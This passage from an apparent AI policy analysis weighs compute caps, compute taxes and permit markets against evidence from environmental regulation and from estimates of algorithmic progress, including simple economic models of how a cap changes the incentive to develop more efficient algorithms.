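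These effects are large for the regulated firms, but those firms hold few of Europe's low-carbon patents. The system therefore raised the total by less than 1% and accounts for only about 2% of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005. Equipment makers do most of the inventing in pollution control, so firms outside the system might have responded to it. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 firms that were likely to supply or buy the technology, and found no compelling evidence that those firms changed their patenting.

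Calel's later study covers only Britain but measures more. He matched 403 regulated firms with 446 others and tracked research spending and carbon emissions as well as patents:

- Low-carbon patents rose by about 25%, and patents for everything else by 4%.
- Low-carbon research spending rose by about 32%, and total research spending by 3%.
- Emissions per pound of revenue did not fall, so the firms had not adopted existing clean equipment on any large scale.

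If these figures are right, the carbon market changed the direction of research and slightly increased its amount. Calel calls them more suggestive than definitive. The figure for low-carbon spending comes from 48 firms that answered a survey in 2008, and the estimated increase per firm drops from £200,000 to £65,000 without the five most extreme cases. When he matched firms within narrower industries, the estimated rise in low-carbon patents shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. But he may also be missing part of the effect, because low-carbon patenting by the 100 most inventive unregulated firms rose after 2005 too, by about as much in total.

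His comparison firms were also regulated. Britain already taxed business energy at the equivalent of £4.50 to £8.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and many firms had agreed to cut emissions in return for a discount. His estimates therefore measure the permit market's added effect on firms that would otherwise have faced those policies. Among the permit studies, this comes closest to comparing permits with a tax. It provides little evidence about which works better at equal strictness, because firms expected the European permit system to be stricter than the tax.

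Calel thinks the European firms did research, unlike the American ones, because they had fewer ready-made solutions. Governments had regulated sulphur for decades before trading began, and scrubbers were a mature technology. Refiners facing the American permit market for lead in petrol had a known substitute process, and makers of ozone-destroying chemicals already had a competitive replacement. Carbon was a newer concern, and although power companies could switch from coal to gas, that alone could deliver at most a tenth of the cuts the EU wanted by 2050.

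European and American firms also had different expectations about permit prices. European firms had reason to expect prices to rise, because contracts for future delivery stayed above the current price and the cap was due to tighten. These expectations could strengthen what would otherwise seem a weak incentive, since permits cost only about €10 a tonne on average between 2005 and 2009 and spent long periods near zero. In a survey that Calel cites, firms that expected higher carbon prices were more likely to innovate. American power companies could see that a bank of unused permits would keep prices low.

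### Charges and fuel prices

Sweden has charged large boilers for emitting nitrogen oxides since 1992, originally at 40 kronor per kilogram. The government returns the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy each one produces, so a plant that is cleaner than average gets back more than it paid. *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009), a study for the OECD, reports that the share of plants with control equipment rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% a year later, and that emissions per unit of energy roughly halved over 15 years. Because the charge made plants measure their emissions continuously, operators also found cheap ways to cut them by adjusting how the fuel burned. Plants responded quickly to a high price, though there was no matched group outside the scheme to compare them with. Most of the response was adoption and learning on the job,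 and the early jump is not evidence of new research.

How much an energy tax changes research depends on how much it adds to the energy prices firms already pay. Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite a 2002 study by Popp, in which a rise of nearly 10% in energy prices eventually raised the share of patents for energy-saving technology by about 3%. They roughly estimate that a carbon price of €10, passed on in full, would raise European industrial energy prices by about 5% and the share of such patents by less than 2%. Both figures fit Nordhaus's view that a modest carbon price leads to little extra innovation.

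*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied patents by about 3,400 car makers, suppliers and individual inventors, and found a larger response. Because fuel taxes differ between countries and firms sell in different places, the study could compare firms exposed to different fuel prices in the same year. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6% fewer for combustion engines. This is a change of direction in the strict sense, since one kind of research grew while the other shrank. The study also found that firms tend to continue with what they have worked on before. A price that redirects research early may therefore have lasting effects, and a firm with a long history of combustion patents needs a stronger incentive to switch.

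Reviewers disagree about how to interpret such results. Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli (2021), in *The effect of carbon pricing on technological change for full energy decarbonization*, found no evidence that carbon prices had produced the technological change needed to eliminate emissions. Van den Bergh and Savin replied the same year that the literature shows a small but positive effect on innovation. The two positions are compatible, because carbon prices have mostly been low and could have increased patenting modestly without producing a new energy system.

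### Efficiency gains in cars and fishing boats

Regulators also need to know how people use better technology. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, studied cars and light trucks sold in the United States between 1980 and 2006. An engineering improvement can give buyers lower fuel use, more power or a heavier vehicle. Knittel used the specifications of individual models to estimate the trade-off between these and how much it improved each year.

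If weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60%. It rose by about 15%, while average horsepower more than doubled and average weight increased by about a quarter. Federal law required a minimum average fuel economy for each manufacturer's fleet, but the standard for cars hardly changed after the mid-1980s, and petrol was cheap for much of the period. Once manufacturers met the standard, they had little reason to use further improvements to save fuel, and their customers wanted faster, larger cars. Knittel measures how the industry used its technical progress, but not whether regulation changed the amount of progress.

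Fishery regulators have often limited the number of boats, or the days they may spend at sea, without directly limiting the catch. A boat can then catch more by making better use of each day. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, the government restricted the number of boats and later their hull size and engine power, but did not restrict their electronics. Robins, Wang and Die (1998) compared the catches of boats with and without satellite navigation. A GPS receiver increased a boat's catching power by 4%, and a receiver with a plotter, which records the boat's track on a chart, increased it by 7%. For crews with three years of experience using both, the increase was 12%.

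Palomares and Pauly (2019) collected more than 50 such estimates in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* and found that fishing power grew by an average of about 2% a year. At that rate, a fleet with a fixed number of boats and days doubles its catching power in 35 years. To hold real fishing effort constant, a regulator would have to cut the permitted days by about 2% every year.

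These gains don't prove that the limits caused the inventions. GPS wasn't developed for prawn fishing, and boats in unregulated fisheries bought it too. Salmon fishing in British Columbia gives clearer evidence of a response to the rule itself. After Canada limited the number of boats there in 1969, owners replaced small boats with larger ones. The government then limited tonnage and later length, but owners kept investing in whatever was still unrestricted, as Peter Pearse described in his royal commission report, *Turning the Tide* (1982). They invested mostly in existing technology, but their response shows why limiting one input rarely holds output constant.

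### How close these cases are to AI

Patenting fell under the American permit markets and rose among firms in the European one. Both were caps, so the choice between a tax and a cap can't explain the difference. The number of ready-made alternatives and the prices firms expected explain it better. A compute cap set above what developers planned to use would probably have little effect on their research, but it could have more if everyone expected it to tighten. Developers who already knew of efficient methods they weren't using would turn to those before inventing new ones.

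None of these studies compares a tax with a permit market of equal strictness, so the theoretical rankings of the two remain largely untested. There is stronger evidence that the direction of research depends on what the rule measures. Under the 90% rule for scrubbers, engineers looked for cheaper ways to reach 90%. AI developers under a fixed risk ceiling might likewise look for cheaper ways to pass the test. A rule that paid for each further reduction in risk would be closer to the sulphur permits, under which research also aimed to remove more of the pollutant.

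Fishing limits are the closest match for a compute cap, because both restrict an input but not how skillfully it is used. Fishing fleets took 35 years to make an efficiency gain that AI developers would make in about nine months, if algorithms still improve at the pace estimated for image classifiers and language models. A compute regulator would therefore have to correct the cap almost continuously, whereas a fishery regulator can correct its limit every few years.

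| Past case | Closest AI rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| US sulphur and nitrogen oxide permits | Tradable risk permits | Instruments in a chimney measure emissions directly, while the risk of an AI catastrophe is an estimate |
| European carbon permits | Industry-wide compute cap with permits | Burning less fuel reduces the harm itself, while a developer can use less compute and build an equally dangerous system |
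| Swedish nitrogen oxide charge | Risk price with the revenue returned to developers | Plants could buy proven equipment within a year |
| Fuel taxes and car patents | Compute tax | Drivers pay the fuel tax and car makers do the research, while AI developers would do both |
| US fuel economy standards | Minimum efficiency standard for AI models | The standard limits fuel per mile and leaves total fuel use free |
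| Limits on boats and fishing days | Compute cap for each developer | Catching power grows far more slowly than algorithmic efficiency |

Patents would also be a poor guide to the effects of an AI rule, because developers keep many of their methods secret. A regulator would learn more from research spending, divided between safety and capability. Calel found that the data needed to judge the European carbon market's effect on research were still missing a decade after the market opened. He recommends collecting such data from the first day of any new programme, when doing so costs little, and also collecting it from competitors outside the programme.

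## What does a compute cap reward, and how far can capability grow beneath it?

A compute cap makes each permitted chip-hour more valuable, which is why people expect it to encourage better algorithms. But it also leaves a developer with fewer chip-hours that a better algorithm could make more productive. Either effect can be larger, so a tighter cap may strengthen or weaken the reward for efficiency.

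### The value of a better algorithm

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A developer uses K units of compute with algorithmic efficiency A, so its effective compute is E = A × K and its revenue is V(E). V′(E) is the revenue from one more unit of effective compute, and V″(E) is the rate at which V′ changes as E grows. V″ is negative if each further unit earns less than the last.

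A binding cap fixes K. Raising A by one small step then adds K times that step to effective compute, and each added unit earns V′(E). The marginal reward for raising A is therefore:

K × V′(E)

Differentiating by K shows how this reward changes with the cap:

V′(E) + E × V″(E) = V′(E) × (1 − R), where R = −E × V″(E) / V′(E)

R is roughly the percentage by which V′ falls when effective compute rises by 1%. Removing 1% of the developer's compute therefore raises the value of each remaining unit by about R%, so the reward for efficiency rises if R is above 1 and falls if R is below 1. The table shows the value of a 1% efficiency gain under three revenue functions, set to 100 before the cut.

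| Revenue function | R | After halving compute | After cutting compute by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of E | 0.5 | 71 | 32 |
| Logarithm of E | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A fixed maximum minus 1/E | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |

It is unclear which row best describes AI. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) assume that a company's benefit from x operations is −1/xᵏ, where k is positive. Applied to effective compute, their formula gives R = k + 1, so a tighter cap always increases the reward. If k is 0.1, halving compute increases the reward by only 7%. They chose this shape because a model's error tends to fall this way as compute grows. Revenue does not have to follow error, since a small drop in error can turn an unreliable product into one that people will pay for.

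Developers' spending, by contrast, suggests that R is below 1. In this model, a developer that pays a constant price for compute responds to a better algorithm by buying more compute if R is below 1, and less if R is above 1. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that efficiency gains usually lead companies to spend more on training because smarter models are so valuable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

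At face value, this suggests that R is below 1 and that a cap would weaken the reward for efficiency. But demand for AI was also growing, which would have raised spending regardless of R. R may also change with scale. For example, small improvements might be very valuable under a cap so tight that a developer could barely offer a useful product.

Spending on algorithm research can rise under a cap even if the reward for it falls. The model assumes that a developer can finance every project that pays for itself, but in practice a developer with a limited budget has to choose between chips and researchers. Suppose it planned to spend $8 billion on chips and $2 billion on algorithm research, and a cap limits its chip spending to $5 billion. It may spend some of the other $3 billion on algorithms, provided the next research project still earns more than the money could earn elsewhere.

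### A tax that permits the same compute

Suppose the developer earns $60 million times the square root of E, where E is its compute, measured in millions of chip-hours at the developer's starting efficiency. Chip-hours rent for $2 each. Without regulation, the developer rents 225 million, because beyond that another chip-hour would earn less than its rent. A cap of 100 million chip-hours or a tax of $1 per chip-hour would each reduce its use to 100 million.

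Under either rule, a 1% gain in efficiency is then worth about $3 million, compared with $4.5 million without regulation. The taxed developer can change its compute after the gain, but doing so adds almost no value for so small an improvement, because its last chip-hour earns only what it costs.

The freedom matters for a large improvement. The table shows what happens if the developer doubles its algorithmic efficiency.

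| Rule | Chip-hours before and after (millions) | Effective compute afterwards | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 225, then 450 | 900 | $450 million |
| Tax of $1 | 100, then 200 | 400 | $300 million |
| Cap of 100 million | 100, then 100 | 200 | $249 million |

Under any revenue function, the taxed developer gains at least as much as the capped one, because it can always keep its compute at 100 million chip-hours and collect the same extra revenue. It will choose another amount only if that is more profitable. It rents more if R is below 1, as here, and rents less to save tax if R is above 1.

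A compute tax is no better for safety research than a cap that starts at the same level, because neither rewards a method that only makes the system safer. In the example, an invention that would double effective compute under the cap quadruples it under the tax.

### When rank decides the prize

Developers also compete with each other, and a customer may care more about which model is best than about how good it is. Suppose two developers divide a $1 billion market in proportion to their effective compute, so that the first one's share is A₁K₁ / (A₁K₁ + A₂K₂). If both are at the same cap, K₁ and K₂ cancel out, and the share depends only on their efficiencies, A₁ and A₂. If they start out equally efficient, a developer that becomes 1% more efficient gains about $2.5 million, however tight the cap is.

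Without the cap, it could have gained the same lead by renting 1% more chips. Under a common cap, efficiency becomes one of the main ways left to compete, along with product design and marketing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, list fields where a slight advantage can earn a disproportionate reward, such as algorithmic trading, litigation and entertainment. In such markets a 1% lead could be worth far more than $2.5 million. Much of that gain would come at the rival's expense, so the two might together spend more on improving algorithms than they jointly gain from the improvements.

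The nearest real case to a compute cap is American export controls, which limit only one side by restricting Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Bornstein and Bedi credit this scarcity with pushing the Chinese company DeepSeek towards efficient methods. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek ran only part of the model for each token, compressed the model's working memory, and did some of its arithmetic at lower precision.

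These savings show what a developer can do with few chips. They are weaker evidence that scarcity caused the inventions, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Companies with plenty of chips also have reasons to economise. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report, for example, that Google cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

### What a fixed cap of 10²⁵ operations permits

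If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what would have taken 10²⁵ × gᵗ FLOP at the start. After three years, the run is equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP if efficiency triples every year, or 2.16 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it rises sixfold every year.

Pilz and colleagues say GPT-4 was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Bornstein and Bedi put the largest runs close to 10²⁷ by January 2026. A cap at 10²⁵, the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, would cut the largest runs by a factor of nearly 100. Developers would regain today's effective compute in 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year, or in 2.6 years if it rose sixfold each year.

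They would still be well behind where they would have been without the cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and increases a thousandfold in two and a half years. Under a fixed cap, only efficiency grows, and the same increase takes more than six years.

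The result depends heavily on the rate, which researchers disagree about. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023 and measures only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead compares models' capabilities across many tests, and its main estimate is a sixfold yearly gain. As a check, the paper also includes a comparison of older models with newer ones that matched them using less compute. The yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

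The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the further training that makes a model better at reasoning or following instructions. Its estimates range from 16× to 60× a year, depending on how it averages the results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of this research, gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training compute.

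| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain and range | What 10²⁵ FLOP matches after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Test results, mostly reflecting pre-training | 6× (2–50× across model families) | 2.16 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 10²⁸ |
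| MIRI | Matching earlier models, forecast for one year | 20× (80% interval 2–200×) | 8 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch AI's range alone runs from 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10³⁰ after three years, a factor of more than 15,000. The range is wide partly because few developers disclose their training compute, so each estimate relies on a small number of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one comparison to a full year would imply an absurd gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

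### Which of these gains would survive under a cap

Some of the highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities but does not raise the highest capability that 10²⁵ FLOP can reach if nobody has trained a larger model. If a cap were set below the existing frontier, however, developers could still use models from before the cap as teachers unless the law restricted that too.

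Past gains may also have depended on the growth in compute itself. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and of the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower level, so its advantage grew with scale. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

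*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, applies this to a fixed amount of compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP it would have doubled only about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the Transformer. If the slower rate also applied at 10²⁵ FLOP, then after three years a run capped at that level would match a run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that used the algorithms available at the start.

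Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than the older estimates imply. As Forethought describes it, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and also prohibiting research on algorithms, on the premise that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If progress at constant compute is slower than that, the case for prohibiting research is weaker.

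The slower rate is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to get results for large models. Their experiments also left out improvements in training data and post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of recent progress, partly because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Progress from better data could continue under a cap.

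All of these calculations assume that developers under a cap could keep improving algorithms at a steady rate, even though the research itself uses compute. Actual progress could be slower or faster. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), the length of task that AI can complete grows only in proportion to the growth of compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case in which AI systems that automate their own development produce dramatically more advanced ones within months on a fixed amount of compute.

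### Caps on a run, a developer or the industry

A cap on single training runs does not limit inference. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses nearly 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion requests a day. At their figure of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per request, a training allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover five days of requests. A developer at the cap could still improve its model's answers by buying more chips and letting the model run longer on each request.

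Developers may also be able to improve models under a cap through post-training, depending on what the law counts as part of a training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The individual post-training methods in Epoch AI's review usually improved models as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. If the cap covered only pre-training, developers would have a strong reason to move compute to post-training. If it covered both, they would look for the best way to divide one allowance between them. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the compute that another model uses to write training data.

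A cap on a developer's total compute covers inference, experiments and training. Chip-hours used to serve customers are unavailable for training, so answering requests with less compute helps the developer train a larger model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the algorithmic efficiency of inference improves about threefold a year, which could free many chip-hours.

But this cap on total compute does not directly limit the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that even if developers' total compute grew more slowly, they could make training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. A developer that uses a tenth of its compute for its largest run could make that run almost ten times larger under the same total. It could also free compute for training by letting customers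 run its models on their own chips, unless the law counted that compute too.

An industry-wide cap prevents firms from escaping the limit by splitting into several companies. But if permits are tradable, one developer can buy enough for a very large run, so the regulator may also want to limit the compute used in any single run. As in Scotchmer's energy market, the permit price may fall when an efficient algorithm spreads, which changes how much the inventor earns.

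The three caps also leave different amounts of hardware in place. Under a run limit, companies can keep filling data centres with chips for inference. If the limit were repealed or broken, a developer could combine years of algorithmic progress with a training run many times larger. A cap on the industry's compute leaves less hardware for such a run, at least if it also slows chip purchases.

In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows a hundredfold by 2033. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the converse objection, that if the agreement failed, the accumulated chips would make the next advance much faster. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter prefers to restrict the supply of compute and let work on algorithms continue, and guesses that this alone would often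 gain 15 to 30 years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would grow 14-million-fold in 15 years, so the guess is plausible only if scarce compute greatly slows the search for better algorithms.

### A permit market designed to reward efficiency

For Bornstein and Bedi, the reward for efficiency is the purpose of a cap. They want to reduce AI's emissions and help universities and small companies compete. Their permit market would cover only the power that companies use for inference, because they fear that a cap on development would harm advanced research. Each company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

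Allowances = operations the company uses × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

A company that needs less power per operation than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances or save them for later.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under this system. In their model, a company that pays a price *a* per operation runs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. If each operation also uses up an allowance the company could have sold for *b*, it runs only (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). The number of allowances does not appear in this formula, and a tax of *b* per operation would have the same effect. The proof therefore supports putting a price on compute by any method, not a cap in particular.

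The allocation formula would reward better chips and cooling more reliably than better algorithms. If a company adopted an algorithm that answered the same requests with half the operations, its power per operation would stay the same. The company would have allowances to sell at first, but its free allocation would also halve once the regulator updated the count of operations.

The formula also would not necessarily limit total compute. With an adjustment factor of 1, a company at the benchmark receives enough allowances to cover every operation counted, and a growing company receives more. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and reduce the number of operations. But if companies' power use per operation falls equally fast, they can run as many operations as before. Developers could also use chips no longer needed for inference to train larger models, which is a gap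 in the market for a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities.

### Who gains access to a capability

Efficiency also determines how many developers can train a model with a given capability. Training costs fall as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, and Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this decline. The access effect lets more people train a model of a given performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets each developer train a better model with the same money.

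In one model of how AI capabilities spread, the largest investors reach a new capability first because they have the most compute, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the largest investors have usually moved on to something more capable, so wider access does not by itself end their lead. The lead shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling beyond which improvements have little practical use.

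A cap on training runs changes the order in which developers reach a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability requires 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and all developers have the same algorithms. Without a cap, the largest developer can reach the capability now, and one limited to 10²⁵ FLOP can reach it in 4.2 years. If every run is capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, both have to wait 4.2 years.

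The cap delays a dangerous capability but removes the interval in which only the leading developer has it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this interval a critical period, because governments can use it to study the danger and prepare defences. Under the cap, governments would have more time before the capability appeared, but no working example to study. If the leader kept its algorithms secret, it would regain some of its advantage, and governments would regain some of the time to study the capability before others had it.

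Bornstein and Bedi see wider access as a safeguard, since it reduces the power of the few companies that can afford the largest models. Wider access is less reassuring for capabilities with which a single careless or hostile user could harm many people. A cap also becomes harder to enforce as smaller clusters suffice to train the same models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with efficiency tripling each year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

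## Would a compute cap also slow the search for better algorithms?

Developers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to use them. Researchers usually test a new method by training models with and without it. Scarce compute can push them towards methods that save it, but it also leaves them with fewer and smaller experiments. Which effect is larger depends on how well careful thinking can replace experiments, and on whether researchers can find the most important methods through small experiments.

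### Can researchers make up for missing experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model how a developer produces algorithmic progress from two inputs, research compute and its researchers' work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is well above 1, researchers can make up for much of the compute lost to a cap by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

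The table applies their formula to a hypothetical developer for which the two inputs start out equally important. In the middle columns, the number of researchers stays constant.

| σ | Research effort after halving compute | After cutting compute by 90% | Researchers needed to offset the halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | Twice as many |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | No number is enough |

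Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms bought far more of it per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58. But the largest models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as those models, the cost of one experiment rose faster than wages, and the same data give an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

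The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to assume that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run never changed, so the second estimate is poor evidence of what happens when that number changes.

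In the second version of the model, the number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by the compute used to train the largest models. A cap that halved both would leave the number of experiments unchanged, and a cap on single training runs alone would raise it. In this version, a cap slows the search only if it cuts research compute by a larger percentage than it cuts the compute used to train the largest models.

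The value of σ will matter more if AI systems take over much of the research. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, adding AI systems as researchers cannot produce explosive progress on fixed compute unless each discovery makes the next one easier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. A cap on all compute could hold that gain down, because the AI systems doing the research and the experiments they propose would draw on the same allowance.

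### What past inventions cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or both. For each method, he added up the floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. The models in the original Transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train on a single machine with eight chips.

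Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations, mostly because they calculate the same result faster, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware, so Barnett also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. For one method, this was equivalent to nearly 500 Nvidia H100 chips.

He then asked which methods researchers could still have developed under a cap. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he expects the same of American chip export controls. His count may even overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers short of compute could have trained fewer models or run their chips for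 longer.

But the compute needed to develop new methods is rising. Excluding the nine methods that took almost no compute, the floating-point operations (FLOP) used per method grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold, while the compute that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the medians for this group in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

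The dates in his catalogue make the finding about half of the methods less reassuring. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed exactly 18 of the 36, and most of those are old:

| Date of the method | Methods in the catalogue | Developed with less than 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 12 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The six methods from 2022 and 2023 that would have fitted under the cap are all faster ways to calculate the same result. None of the recent methods that changed what the model computes or how it learns would have fitted. Limits on operations and limits on hardware rule out different inventions, so a developer restricted to both 10²¹ FLOP and eight H100s could have developed only about a third of the methods in the catalogue.

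This pattern may have emerged because the easy discoveries are running out, or simply because researchers had more chips and ran bigger experiments. Barnett finds that teams with more hardware used more operations, which fits either explanation. He lacks hardware figures for 13 of the 36 methods, including all eight from 2024, so his result for eight H100s comes mostly from older work.

A count of inventions also ignores their value. It gives the Transformer the same weight as RMSNorm, a small refinement that keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range. But the Transformer accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, on their logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from the better balance of model size and data that DeepMind found in its Chinchilla experiments. The Transformer paper's experiments were among the least compute-intensive in Barnett's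 catalogue, while the Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed the Transformer work, the more valuable of the two, but blocked the Chinchilla experiments.

Barnett's low compute figure for the Transformer is misleading because its inventors tested it on translation, and the figure excludes the far larger amount of compute that other researchers later used to show how well it worked in large language models. His figures also exclude failed experiments, so he calls them a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Suppose a laboratory has 10²⁵ FLOP for research in 2028 and each project takes 10²⁴. It can run ten projects, and if nine fail, Barnett's method would count only the successful one, which is a tenth of the compute the laboratory used to make that discovery.

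### Why a small test can miss a large improvement

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into two groups. A compute-independent advance saves about the same proportion of compute in small and large models. A compute-dependent advance does little in a small model, or makes it worse, but saves much more in a large one.

Part of a model's error shrinks as developers use more compute. This part is often close to a × C^(−α), where C is compute, a is a constant, and a larger α means that the error shrinks faster. If a new method has a larger α than the old one, the ratio of the compute the old method would need to the compute the new one needs is proportional to:

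C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

Suppose α is 30% larger for the new method, and the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ratio of the compute the old method needs to the compute the new one needs for the same performance then roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one, and a researcher who can't run a larger test may abandon it. At 10²² FLOP, the old method would need about 16 times as much compute as the new one, and at 10²⁵ FLOP about 126 times as much.

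Multi-query attention saves memory by having parts of a model share stored information. This saving hardly matters until the model is large enough to run short of memory. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parts for each token, but choosing those parts takes extra work, which may not be worthwhile in a small model.

Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, the values a model learns in training. The table shows how many times as much compute the baseline needed to reach the same error as each method, so a figure below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

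| Method | Expected type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

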